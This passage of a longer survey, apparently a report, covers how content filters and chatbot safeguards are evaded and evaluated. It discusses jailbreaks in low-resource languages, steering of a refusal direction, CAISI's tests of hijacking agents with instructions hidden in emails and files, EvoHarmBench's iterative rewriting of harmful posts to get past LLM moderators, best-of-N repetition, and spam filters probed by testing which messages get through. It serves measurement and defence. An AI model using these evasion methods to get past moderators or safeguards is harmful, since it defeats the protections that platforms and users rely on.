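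But the 83.49% comes from requests with the English jailbreak prompt added. The comparable figure for translation alone is the 7.9% mentioned above, which is lower than DeepSeek's. The Zulu results are better evidence of progress. GPT-4 answered 53% of the Zulu instructions in 2023, while its successor GPT-4o stayed below 10% in the newer test. Even this comparison is rough, because the two teams used different requests.

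The newer test was also small, with only 47 requests, because Marx and Dunaiski kept only those that survived translation into the language and back into English especially well. DeepSeek's 17.4% represents about eight harmful answers. A model that would answer 15% of such requests in the long run has about a one-in-seven chance of scoring below 10% on this test, by answering four or fewer of the 47. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how the newest ones behave.

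Spreading a request over a longer conversation sharply raised the rates of harmful answers, but it did so in English too, where 53% to 84% of the conversations ended with one.

A low success rate can also reflect a bad translation. In the longer conversations, machine-translated Xhosa and Zulu produced more nonsense and fewer harmful answers than Afrikaans did. When native speakers corrected the opening message and led the conversations, the success rate in Zulu rose by about 13 percentage points. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the rise to the better language. But the rate in English, where nothing was translated, rose by 15 points when people took over from the automated test, so much of the improvement may have come from people adapting to the replies.

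A month later, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) reported much worse results in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages, and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. Qwen2.5 refused only 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic.

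Both sets of results can be right. Companies that sell a chatbot worldwide have more reason to train it to refuse harmful requests in many languages, and they may add guard models. Developers of small open models usually leave guard models to whoever deploys the model. The two teams also tested mostly different languages, and only Swahili was in both low-resource sets.

They also counted different things. Marx and Dunaiski counted harmful answers, while Aziz and colleagues counted refusals, and a garbled reply is neither. In Deng and colleagues' test of a small Llama 2 model, only 1% of replies to harmful Bengali requests were unsafe, but 41% were incoherent or irrelevant. This model would look very safe in Bengali if testers counted only harmful answers, but much more dangerous than it was if they counted only refusals. Testers should report harmful answers, refusals and unusable replies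 separately.

A company that builds a Swahili service on a small open model shouldn't assume that results for GPT-4o apply to that model. It also shouldn't rely on the model's poor Swahili for protection, because a later version may read the language better, as with Base64.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it without acting on it. The same two explanations are possible when a guard passes an encoded request. Aziz and colleagues tried to find out which explanation applied to the model by examining its internal numbers, called activations.

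They worked out the average activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, using only the ten high-resource languages. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction, *v*, which they scaled to a length of one. The harmfulness score of a request *x* is then

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

where *h*(*x*) stands for the activations at the end of the request. The dot means multiplying each number in *h*(*x*) by the matching number in *v* and adding up the results. The more the activations resemble those for typical harmful requests, the higher the score.

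To check that this direction affected refusals, they removed it from the activations while the models were running. Refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

They then calculated the same score for requests in the other languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the worst results were far better than chance. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer reached the range where the models usually refuse. Adding some of the direction back to the activations restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones.

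A model can separate harmful from harmless requests and still refuse too few of the harmful ones. For example, suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses every request that scores above a threshold.

| Language and threshold | Average harmful score | Average harmless score | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, threshold 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 98% | 2% |
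| Low-resource language, threshold 4 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 42% | 0.1% |
| Low-resource language, threshold 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 92% | 8% |

In the low-resource language, a random harmful request still outscores a random harmless one about 98% of the time. But the model refuses only 42% of harmful requests because the threshold suits English. Lowering the threshold to 2.4, halfway between the average harmful and harmless scores in that language, raises the share refused to 92%. Using 2.4 in English would make the model refuse about a third of harmless requests, so each language needs its own threshold.

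A real model has no single threshold that a developer can lower, and the score may measure more than harm. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which may also differ in length or style. In the previous section's cipher experiments, a difference in length made the probe's results misleading. The effect of removing the direction is stronger evidence because it shows that the score is at least connected to refusal.

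### What 32 examples achieved

Aziz and colleagues next tried to fix the models without retraining them. They built a small classifier that summarises a request's activations in ten numbers, trained it on the high-resource languages, and recalibrated it for each low-resource language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. If the classifier labels a request harmful, the program adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. Otherwise it removes the direction, which makes the model less likely to refuse a harmless request.

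The table gives averages for the six low-resource languages, before and after the repair.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% |
| Average | 43.9% → 67.2% | 9.9% → 12.7% |

This is a large improvement for 64 examples per language, and the repair slowed the models by only about 1% to 2%. But the average is still about 20 points below what the same models scored in high-resource languages without any repair.

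Some of the improvement didn't depend on the new examples. With a classifier calibrated only on high-resource languages, the average still rose to 54.5%. But Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 24.3%. The method removes the harmfulness direction from anything the classifier labels harmless, so a wrong label can prevent a refusal. For anyone copying the method, a version that only adds the direction is worth trying first.

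In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless, so better calibration might help. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of the remaining failures as harmful, but the model still didn't refuse after the program added the direction, so changing the threshold can't fix those.

### Translate, retrain or recalibrate

A builder who already has a good English filter can translate each message into English and filter the translation. Bell and colleagues (2025) found this more accurate than multilingual toxicity classifiers for most low-resource languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies. Translating also lets the builder keep one filter and one set of rules.

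Translating a message into English before filtering it should work best against people who used a translation service to disguise an English request. Marx and Dunaiski's 47 requests are an extreme case, since the two researchers kept only those that Google Translate could turn back into something close to the original English. An English filter would have worked well on those translations.

Native speakers' own writing is harder. A translator may soften an insult, miss a slur, as in the Burmese post about a "rainbow", or lose wordplay such as the Chinese homophones described earlier. As with spelling repair, the filter should score the original message as well as the translation, and a human moderator should see any message whose translation makes little sense. Translating every message also takes time and computing power, which matters more to a busy forum than to a service that receives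 a few hundred messages a day.

A multilingual guard model avoids the translation step. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, started with a model already trained on text in 100 languages. They grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similarly the model represented them, then chose one or two from each cluster, for a total of 13 training languages. They call these high-resource, although one is Swahili. They translated labelled safe and unsafe text into the 13 languages and trained the guard on the translations.

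The guard's training in one language carried over well to related ones. In a separate test, a version trained only on Hindi had an F1 score of 0.86 on Sindhi, as good as a version trained on Sindhi itself. The larger of the two CREST models averaged between 0.83 and 0.86 in eleven low-resource languages it had not been trained on, compared with 0.86 in English. It has only about half a billion parameters, so a small company could afford to run it on every message.

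Those tests were machine-translated, like the training data, so they may overstate how well the guard works. The larger model's score fell to 0.57 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection that reflects local norms and was not machine-translated. The model scored 0.93 on Deng and colleagues' requests, but those are all harmful, so they can't show whether it flags harmless ones. It scored only 0.70 on XSTest, which checks whether a filter flags harmless requests that look dangerous. The XSTest result should matter much more to a buyer.

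Some guards have a narrower purpose, such as separating jailbreak prompts from benign ones. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, trained a detector of this kind to give jailbreak prompts with the same intent similar internal representations in 11 languages. It achieved an F1 score of 0.985, and 0.971 in languages absent from its training. Because it was trained to detect jailbreaks, it may miss a harmful question asked directly in Khmer.

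Developers who control the chatbot can also extend its refusal training. Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate 50 English examples, 30% of them about unsafe requests, into nine languages, and then trained it on all 500 examples. Unsafe replies to translated requests fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. When they raised the share of safety examples from zero to 100%, accuracy on general questions fell from 47% to 35%. They suspect the brief refusals in the training data partly caused the drop.

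Training a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even when all the text is harmless, according to work by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) that Lemofouet and colleagues review. A company that adapts an open model to Hausa, for example, should repeat its English safety tests afterwards.

Recalibration requires the least data. Aziz and colleagues' version needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have, but the same idea applies to any guard or toxicity classifier that outputs a score. The builder collects labelled examples in each language and uses them to set that language's threshold. This helps only if harmful texts already tend to score higher than harmless ones, so the builder should check that first. If the scores overlap almost completely, no threshold will separate the two groups, and the filter needs translation or more training.

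Thirty-two harmless examples are too few to estimate the false positive rate. A filter that wrongly flags 9% of harmless messages has about one chance in twenty of flagging none of the 32. Harmful examples may be scarce in a low-resource language, but ordinary harmless messages are easy to find on any site people use. A builder should collect at least several hundred of them before applying a lower threshold.

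Separate thresholds for each language also require the filter to identify the language, which is difficult when people mix two languages in a sentence, as many do every day. A multilingual guard may work better on such text. On a test of mixed-language requests, the larger CREST model had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for Llama Guard 3.

For a small service, translating messages before filtering them is probably the best start, if a speaker of the language checks a sample of the translations. A service with a lot of traffic in a language will use less computing power with a multilingual guard, and should set the guard's threshold using its own users' messages.

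None of these remedies will find a danger that the English training data never mentioned. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which a language model, asked in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A translated list of English test questions would be unlikely to include those products. Builders need Hausa speakers to write some of the test questions and to identify which alarming-looking phrases are ordinary in Hausa.

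## Testing a filter against people who keep trying

The usual way to test a filter is to run it once on a fixed collection of texts that people have labelled. This measures how well it handles disguises that somebody has thought of before. But spammers, TikTok creators and jailbreakers change a blocked message and send it again, and a single run can't measure how well the filter handles these repeated attempts.

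### HateCheck's paired sentences

Developers often test a classifier on part of their own data, set aside before training. If the data contain hardly any leetspeak, the test will contain hardly any either, and a classifier's failure to read it will barely lower its score. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents a test set designed to expose particular weaknesses. It contains 3,728 short English sentences, divided into 29 tests that each cover one kind of hateful or harmless text.

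Each harmless sentence differs as little as possible from a hateful one. "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants", so a classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will get one of them wrong. Five of the tests cover altered spelling, such as "haet" for "hate". A tester can compare these results with those for normally spelled sentences.

The table shows the share of sentences that each of three classifiers labelled correctly. Two are versions of BERT that Röttger and colleagues trained on different collections of tweets. The third is Perspective as it was in December 2020.

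| Test | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements of hatred | 89% | 91% | 99% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 70% | 59% | 89% |
| Letters missing | 59% | 48% | 74% |
| Spaces between words missing | 68% | 51% | 80% |
| Spaces added inside words | 44% | 38% | 74% |
| Leetspeak | 48% | 44% | 68% |
| Harmless: quoting hate speech to condemn it | 27% | 33% | 16% |

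Perspective performed best on altered spelling and worst on text that quoted hate speech to object to it. HateCheck's spelling tests contain only hateful sentences, so a builder who uses them should add harmless misspelled counterparts, such as "I haet Mondays".

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these classifiers because 69% of the sentences in the set are hateful. A program that labelled every sentence hateful would have scored 69%, while the two versions of BERT scored 63% and 60%. A fourth classifier, SiftNinja, labelled 87% of the harmless sentences correctly, but only because it flagged so few sentences overall, including just 9% of the hateful ones.

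A test written in one language has to be adapted, as well as translated, for use in others. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, needed different spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. It also leaves out reclaimed slurs, insults a group has adopted for itself, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

Some of the weaknesses have persisted. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed a lot of indirect hate speech and flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies opposing hate speech.

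Passing one of HateCheck's tests shows only that a filter lacks one known weakness, as Röttger and colleagues themselves warn. The test sentences don't change, so they can't include newly invented code words. If developers train a filter on those sentences, a high score also means very little.

### Two filters with the same score

Suppose a site receives a million messages, of which 5,000 are harmful, and the writers have disguised 1,000 of the harmful ones. The table compares two hypothetical filters.

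| Harmful messages | Number | Caught by filter A | Caught by filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4,000 | 3,600 (90%) | 3,800 (95%) |
| Disguised | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| All | 5,000 | 4,000 (80%) | 4,000 (80%) |

Both filters have an overall recall of 80%, although B misses four-fifths of the disguised messages. If both also flag 1% of the 995,000 harmless messages, each produces 9,950 false positives. Each filter's precision is then about 29%, because only 4,000 of the 13,950 messages it flags are harmful.

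The 80% also depends on how many people disguise their text, which can change quickly once they notice that it works. If every harmful writer did this, filter A's recall would fall to 40% and its precision to about 17%, while filter B's recall and precision would fall to 20% and 9%, even with no change to either filter.

An overall false positive rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless messages contain words like "seggs" and the filter flags 30% of them. The overall rate would still be 1%, but these messages would account for 3,000 false positives, nearly a third of the total, despite being only 1% of the harmless messages.

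A random sample won't show much of this. Among 10,000 messages from this site, a tester would find about 50 harmful ones, about 10 of them disguised. If filter A caught four of those ten, its real recall on disguised messages could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 70%. Testers therefore need to collect several hundred disguised messages separately, both harmful and harmless, and report the results for each group.

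### Twelve rounds of revision

In adaptive testing, testers revise their attempts based on the filter's earlier decisions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that this can greatly change the result. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attempts to take over a software agent by hiding instructions in the emails and files it reads. The best existing method worked 11% of the time on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the agent's tasks to develop new methods for that particular model. The best new method worked 81% of the time on tasks they had held back.

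EvoHarmBench, which Jian and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba published in August 2026, applies the idea to content moderation. They collected 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts cover pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising meant to lure customers elsewhere. Experts wrote down what each post really meant, and a program grouped posts with similar meanings and disguises into 229 clusters.

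The test then treats each cluster as one problem, and repeats these steps for twelve rounds:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster, following a single set of instructions.
2. The moderator under test, which is also a language model, decides whether to block each rewritten post and gives a reason.
3. Another model compares each rewritten post with the original and rates from 1 to 5 how well a person could still recognise the harmful meaning.
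4. A further model uses the decisions, reasons and ratings to revise the instructions. The program keeps the revision only if the cluster's score rises.

The instructions have to work for up to 25 posts at once, so a lucky result with one post counts for little. The test finds something closer to a method people could share.

A rewritten post counts as a success only if the moderator passes it and its readability rating is at least 3. Otherwise a model could score 100% by turning every post into random letters. Suppose a cluster has 25 posts and the moderator passes 22 of the rewritten versions, but 4 of those are rated below 3 for readability. The attack success rate is 18 out of 25, or 72%, instead of 88%.

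Jian and colleagues also gave each moderator the original posts once, to measure how much the revisions helped posts get through. The table shows the share of harmful posts that got through with and without revision.

| Moderator | Original posts, one try | After twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
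| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

On a single try, GPT-5.5 looked clearly better than Gemini, but after twelve rounds the two were level. The results changed even more in one cluster of posts that advertised contact details, where the moderators caught every post on the single try but let through 94.2% of the rewritten ones. A builder who saw only the single-try result would have thought that cluster was the safest part of the system.

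Most of the increase came in the early rounds, so a builder with little money for testing can learn a lot from a shorter test.

Three small open models did worse, with an average attack success rate of 91.2% across their original and fine-tuned versions. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 5,000 real posts, half of them harmful. This lowered the attack success rate from 92.2% to 89.1% for the smallest model, hardly changed it for the second (91.2% to 91.4%), and raised it from 90.6% to 92.5% for the third. Fine-tuning may have helped so little for the same reason that retraining on misspellings helped much less against new kinds of alteration.

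### How far to trust the 80%

Few real users get as much feedback as the rewriting model, which received the moderator's reasons after every round and could use about 300 decisions for a cluster of 25 posts. Most platforms explain little about their decisions, and many would notice someone who submitted 300 versions of an ad for a gambling site.

Jian and colleagues also measured the final success rate on the same posts they had used to improve the instructions. CAISI's method of keeping some cases back is better, because instructions can fit the quirks of particular posts. Another of their tests provides a partial check. They gave rewritten posts from the test of one leading moderator to another, and 49% to 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% on the moderator they had practised on. The lower range may be a fairer estimate for someone who rehearses on a public chatbot before posting to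 a platform that uses a different model.

The attack success rate depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, it was 73.0% when a DeepSeek model rewrote the text, 39.9% with a smaller Qwen model, and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused or produced harmless text. The GPT-5.5 rate was lower than the 37.1% that got past Gemini with no rewriting. A company that tested its filter with a reluctant rewriting model could easily mistake the model's refusals for the filter's strength.

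The readability ratings are the weakest part of the study. The model that gave them could see the original post, which a stranger scrolling through a feed can't. Human annotators checked 438 rewritten posts that had passed moderation, and found the harmful meaning in 84% of those the model had rated readable and 77% of those it had rated unreadable. Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are, if anything, too low. But the ratings barely predicted what the annotators found, and the annotators had to decide whether the original meaning survived, which is easier than noticing it unprompted. To find out what strangers understand, a tester would have to show them only the rewritten posts.

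The moderators had instructions to pass a post when the evidence was unclear, which must account for some of the misses. But the instructions were the same in both tests, so they can't explain the rise from 38.4% to 80.3%. EvoHarmBench contains no harmless posts, so it doesn't measure false positives.

The results come from Chinese platforms, where writers have many more homophones available than in English, and most of the large models in the table now have newer successors, so 73% is not a reliable estimate for a current model or an English forum. The gap between one try and twelve rounds seems more likely to hold in other settings, since CAISI found an even larger gap with a different model, language and kind of attack.

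### What twenty attempts add up to

Persistence pays even for someone who learns nothing from a refusal. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past a filter, whatever happened before. The chance that twenty attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. In general, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

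where *p* is the chance for a single attempt. A filter that stops 95% of attempts may therefore stop only about a third of the people who are willing to make twenty.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, observed something similar without any disguise or jailbreak. Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, refused all 50 harmful requests when they sent each one once. When they sent each request 100 times in the same words, the grading program found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure at 42%. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a request it has refused before.

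Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. One reason is that an average of 5% can combine requests with very different rates.

| How a 5% average might arise | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| Half have a 10% chance, half have none | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| One in twenty always succeeds, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

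CAISI's results fall between these extremes. Its testers repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would have been practically certain to succeed.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in jailbreak attempts on several leading models. The formula worked well for any single request. The average success rate over all requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests kept failing for thousands of attempts.

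A tester can allow for this by measuring how much the requests differ. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a fixed number of attempts, *n*, at each request and fit a curve to the spread of success rates. The curve gives a number, α, which is small when many requests very rarely succeed. To estimate the share of requests that would still fail after a larger number of attempts, *N*, they multiply the share that failed all *n* attempts by (*n*/*N*)^α.

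Suppose 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts each, and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, about 40% × 0.1^0.4, or 16%, should still not have succeeded, so 84% should have. Treating all the requests as equally hard would give 99.99%. In tests of this method, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on data from 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

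Attempts also affect one another. A keyword filter always returns the same result for the same text, so resending blocked text achieves nothing. A person who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, but will do worse if the service suspends their account after the fifth refusal.

### Reading a published attack success rate

A company that advertises a rate of 3% and a researcher who reports 96% may have tested equally good filters. These questions help clarify what a figure means.

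1. **What counted as a success?** Nguyen and colleagues graded the same kind of attack, translation into low-resource languages, in two ways. Counting every reply without a standard refusal phrase gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that checked for a specific and convincing answer gave 2.7%. When they examined 50 of the replies from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English. For a disguised post, the equivalent check is whether people can still read it, and for a jailbreak it is whether the answer is any good.

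2. **How often is the grader wrong?** Suppose that 5% of attempts really succeed, and that the grader recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 10% of the failures. It will report 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 14%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a grader can also make different mistakes on different systems. In their example, two systems are equally easy to jailbreak and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. Human graders are a better standard but not a perfect one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that some apparent mistakes by automatic graders may really be uncertainty in the human labels.

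3. **How many attempts did each request get?** Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which a new jailbreak scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new one had 392 chances per request and the older one had a single chance. Also check whether one success was enough. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request only if every attempt succeeds, which makes sense for measuring how reliable an attack is. With a 50% chance per attempt and five attempts, the first rule gives 97% and the second gives 3%.

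4. **How capable was the attacker, and what could they see?** Look for the rewriting model, the feedback it received and whether the testers kept some cases back. Even the arrangement of the attempts can matter. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a method that rephrased requests beat one that used fictional stories by 64% to 32%. It lost by 16% to 66% after they limited both to five replies and cut the first method from five lines of rephrasing to one.

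5. **What would plain repetition have achieved?** Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its replies set to vary a lot, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of them. The best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. The elaborate method may have added very little.

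6. **Were the texts really harmful?** The same 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A chatbot that answers such questions is doing its job, but the study would have recorded a failure.

7. **How many harmless texts did the filter flag?** Ask for separate figures for harmless texts with unusual spelling and for each language.

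8. **How large and how recent was the test?** With only 50 requests, a measured rate of 10% could easily mean a true rate anywhere from 4% to 21%. The report should also name the exact version of the filter and the date. If the developer has retrained it since, run at least part of the test again.

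## Running the filter: feedback, retraining and the cost to honest users

Once a filter goes live, the people it blocks start writing differently, so test results from before the launch slowly go out of date. Some are spammers trying to get past the filter, while others have broken no rule but have concluded that certain words will get them blocked. Every choice about how to run the filter affects both groups, and the operator often can't tell them apart.

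### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between the filter's operator and the spammer. The operator gains from correct decisions, loses from mistakes, and may have to spend resources collecting information about a message, though for email this takes almost none. The spammer gains when a spam gets through but loses something with every change to it. Changing an advertisement until it no longer sells anything also counts as a loss.

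In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for getting a spam through and lost one point for each word added. Suppose a message scores 12 above the filter's threshold and each innocent word lowers its score by 1.5. Eight words will get it through, so the spammer adds them, losing 8 points to gain 20. A message 40 above the threshold would need 27 words, and the spammer would lose more points than it gained, so it sends the message unchanged.

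The filter can use this reasoning against the spammer. Someone who pays for each word adds no more than necessary, so disguised spam should end up only just on the passing side of the threshold. For each message *m*, the improved filter recalculates how likely a spammer is to send it:

P(*m* arrives | spam) = the sum of P(*x* | spam) over every original spam *x* that the spammer would turn into *m*

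The sum includes *m* itself only if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. The filter may therefore let through an honest message that looks like blatant spam, because a real spammer would have disguised it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter was naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, as Graham's program does. The table shows how many of the 481 spams each filter missed when the operator considered a false positive ten times as bad as a false negative.

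| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message with added words, while the improved one did as well as if nothing had been disguised. The improved filter blocked only one legitimate message, in the synonym test, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

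These gains are probably larger than a real filter would achieve. The improved filter was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed. A year later, Lowd and Meek called such assumptions unrealistic in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. A spammer who added a few more words than necessary would produce messages that don't match the strategy built into the filter.

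Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, and the two never stabilized. When spammers overused an innocent word, the next version of the filter stopped treating it as innocent. Spammers then dropped the word, and the following version treated it as innocent again. Each version was trained only on the latest round of messages, so an operator who keeps old spam in the training data should have less trouble with this cycle.

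### Guessing and learning from the answers

Lowd and Meek studied how much a spammer gains from seeing a filter's decisions. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter sets the weights of all the words together to separate spam from good mail as well as possible. At a false positive rate of 10%, it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. The false positive rate was so high partly because users had mislabelled some messages.

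Lowd and Meek then estimated how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who can't see the filter's decisions has to guess which words to use. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because many spammers had already tried them. Common English words worked, but it took at least 845 of them. The best guesses were words that are frequent in news articles or forum posts and rare in spam.

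A spammer with an account behind the filter can send test messages and see which arrive. The spammer changes one word at a time until a message is right at the threshold. After that, a single test shows whether adding a particular word changes the filter's decision. The table gives the number of added words needed, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
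|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Using the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searching for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The more accurate filter was easier to beat than naive Bayes for a spammer who could test it, because it gave some innocent words very large weights. Training it to use smaller weights made spammers need 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. An operator who chooses a filter on accuracy alone could easily pick the more vulnerable one.

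According to Hayes's article in American Scientist, John Graham-Cumming reviewed experiments by several groups and concluded that adding innocent text is likely to work only if the spammer gets feedback. The 112 words in the first row seem to contradict this, but a spammer without feedback wouldn't have known which list to use. The news words that worked well against naive Bayes were the worst of four lists against the other filter, and getting past that filter took 735 of them. Feedback doesn't seem strictly necessary, but it makes an attack much more efficient and reliable.

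Whether testing a filter is worth a spammer's effort depends on how many people the filter protects. For a mailing of 10 million emails, 69,000 tests come to about one per 145 emails, but for a filter that guards 1,000 accounts, they come to 69 per account, which hardly any spammer would bother with. A small site loses this protection if it rents the same filter as thousands of others, because a word list that works on one site may work on all of them.

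Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They disguised the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, added the set to the training data with extra weight, and tested the filters on 5,000 other messages. Before retraining, adding the most effective words to spam cut the amount blocked by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack.

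The spammer in this test kept using the same word lists after the filter had learned them. A new list would presumably have worked for a while, so the benefit of retraining depends on whether the filter adapts faster than the spammer. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" it does.

### What to tell someone whose message is blocked

The argument for telling users little about a filter's decisions is that every answer helps an evader. In EvoHarmBench, the rewriting model received the moderator's reasons and roughly doubled its success rate in twelve rounds. Withholding reasons therefore slows evaders down, but it doesn't stop them, since Lowd and Meek's spammer never received a reason and needed only to see which messages arrived.

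Hiding the decision itself is more effective, and email services routinely do this by moving a message to the spam folder without telling the sender. A determined spammer can still open an account with the service and check where test messages land. Lowd and Meek also considered giving some wrong answers on purpose, but rejected the idea because a spammer can repeat each test and average out the errors, while honest users suffer from the mistakes.

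When posts on a social network disappear without explanation, people make up their own reasons, a problem that silent filtering doesn't cause in email. The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a republished BBC article, describes users acting on a supposed secret list of words and how their behaviour shapes the algorithm whether or not they are right. Zhao expects clearer rules and better-calibrated moderation to reduce unnecessary algospeak.

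Creators kept disguising words despite Douyin's assurances. Zhao attributes this to distrust among creators who had seen others punished or whose own view counts had fallen without explanation. A specific reason for each removal would probably be more convincing than a general assurance from a vice-president.

Users also have an interest in knowing why a post was removed, regardless of whether explanations improve the filter. Someone who has lost a post, and perhaps income, can't contest the decision without knowing what it was based on. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users specific reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and to disclose the use of automated tools. It makes an exception for deceptive bulk advertising, where an explanation would mostly help spammers.

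For most sites, a sensible notice names the rule, quotes the passage and offers human review. It leaves out the score and the threshold, because a score shows the user the effect of every small change even while the message stays blocked. Quoting the passage helps someone who only wants to respell an insult. That drawback seems acceptable on a forum, but a filter for weapons requests should reveal less.

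### Limiting attempts and suspending accounts

A filter that stops 95% of independent attempts may let through most people who try twenty times, so limiting attempts can matter as much as improving the filter. If each account could send only 20 test messages a day, the 3,083 tests in the table would take one account about five months, but a spammer with 155 accounts could finish in a day. How well a limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to get new accounts, which a phone check or a waiting period can make more difficult.

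People the filter wrongly blocks also try again, often many times. The digital rights group EFF recalls that AOL's early profanity filters prevented Vietnamese users from mentioning friends named "Phuc" in chat rooms. A strict limit on retries would have locked those users out for writing a friend's name. Increasing the delay after each refusal is gentler than a fixed cut-off, and after several refusals a human reviewer can check whether the filter is at fault.

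Suspending an account stops its user from testing the filter with it and makes evasion harder. But it also means a much heavier penalty for users the filter flags by mistake. Five of the nineteen TikTok creators whom Klug and Yurechko interviewed had temporarily lost the ability to upload videos, and three had received temporary or permanent bans, all for posts they considered harmless.

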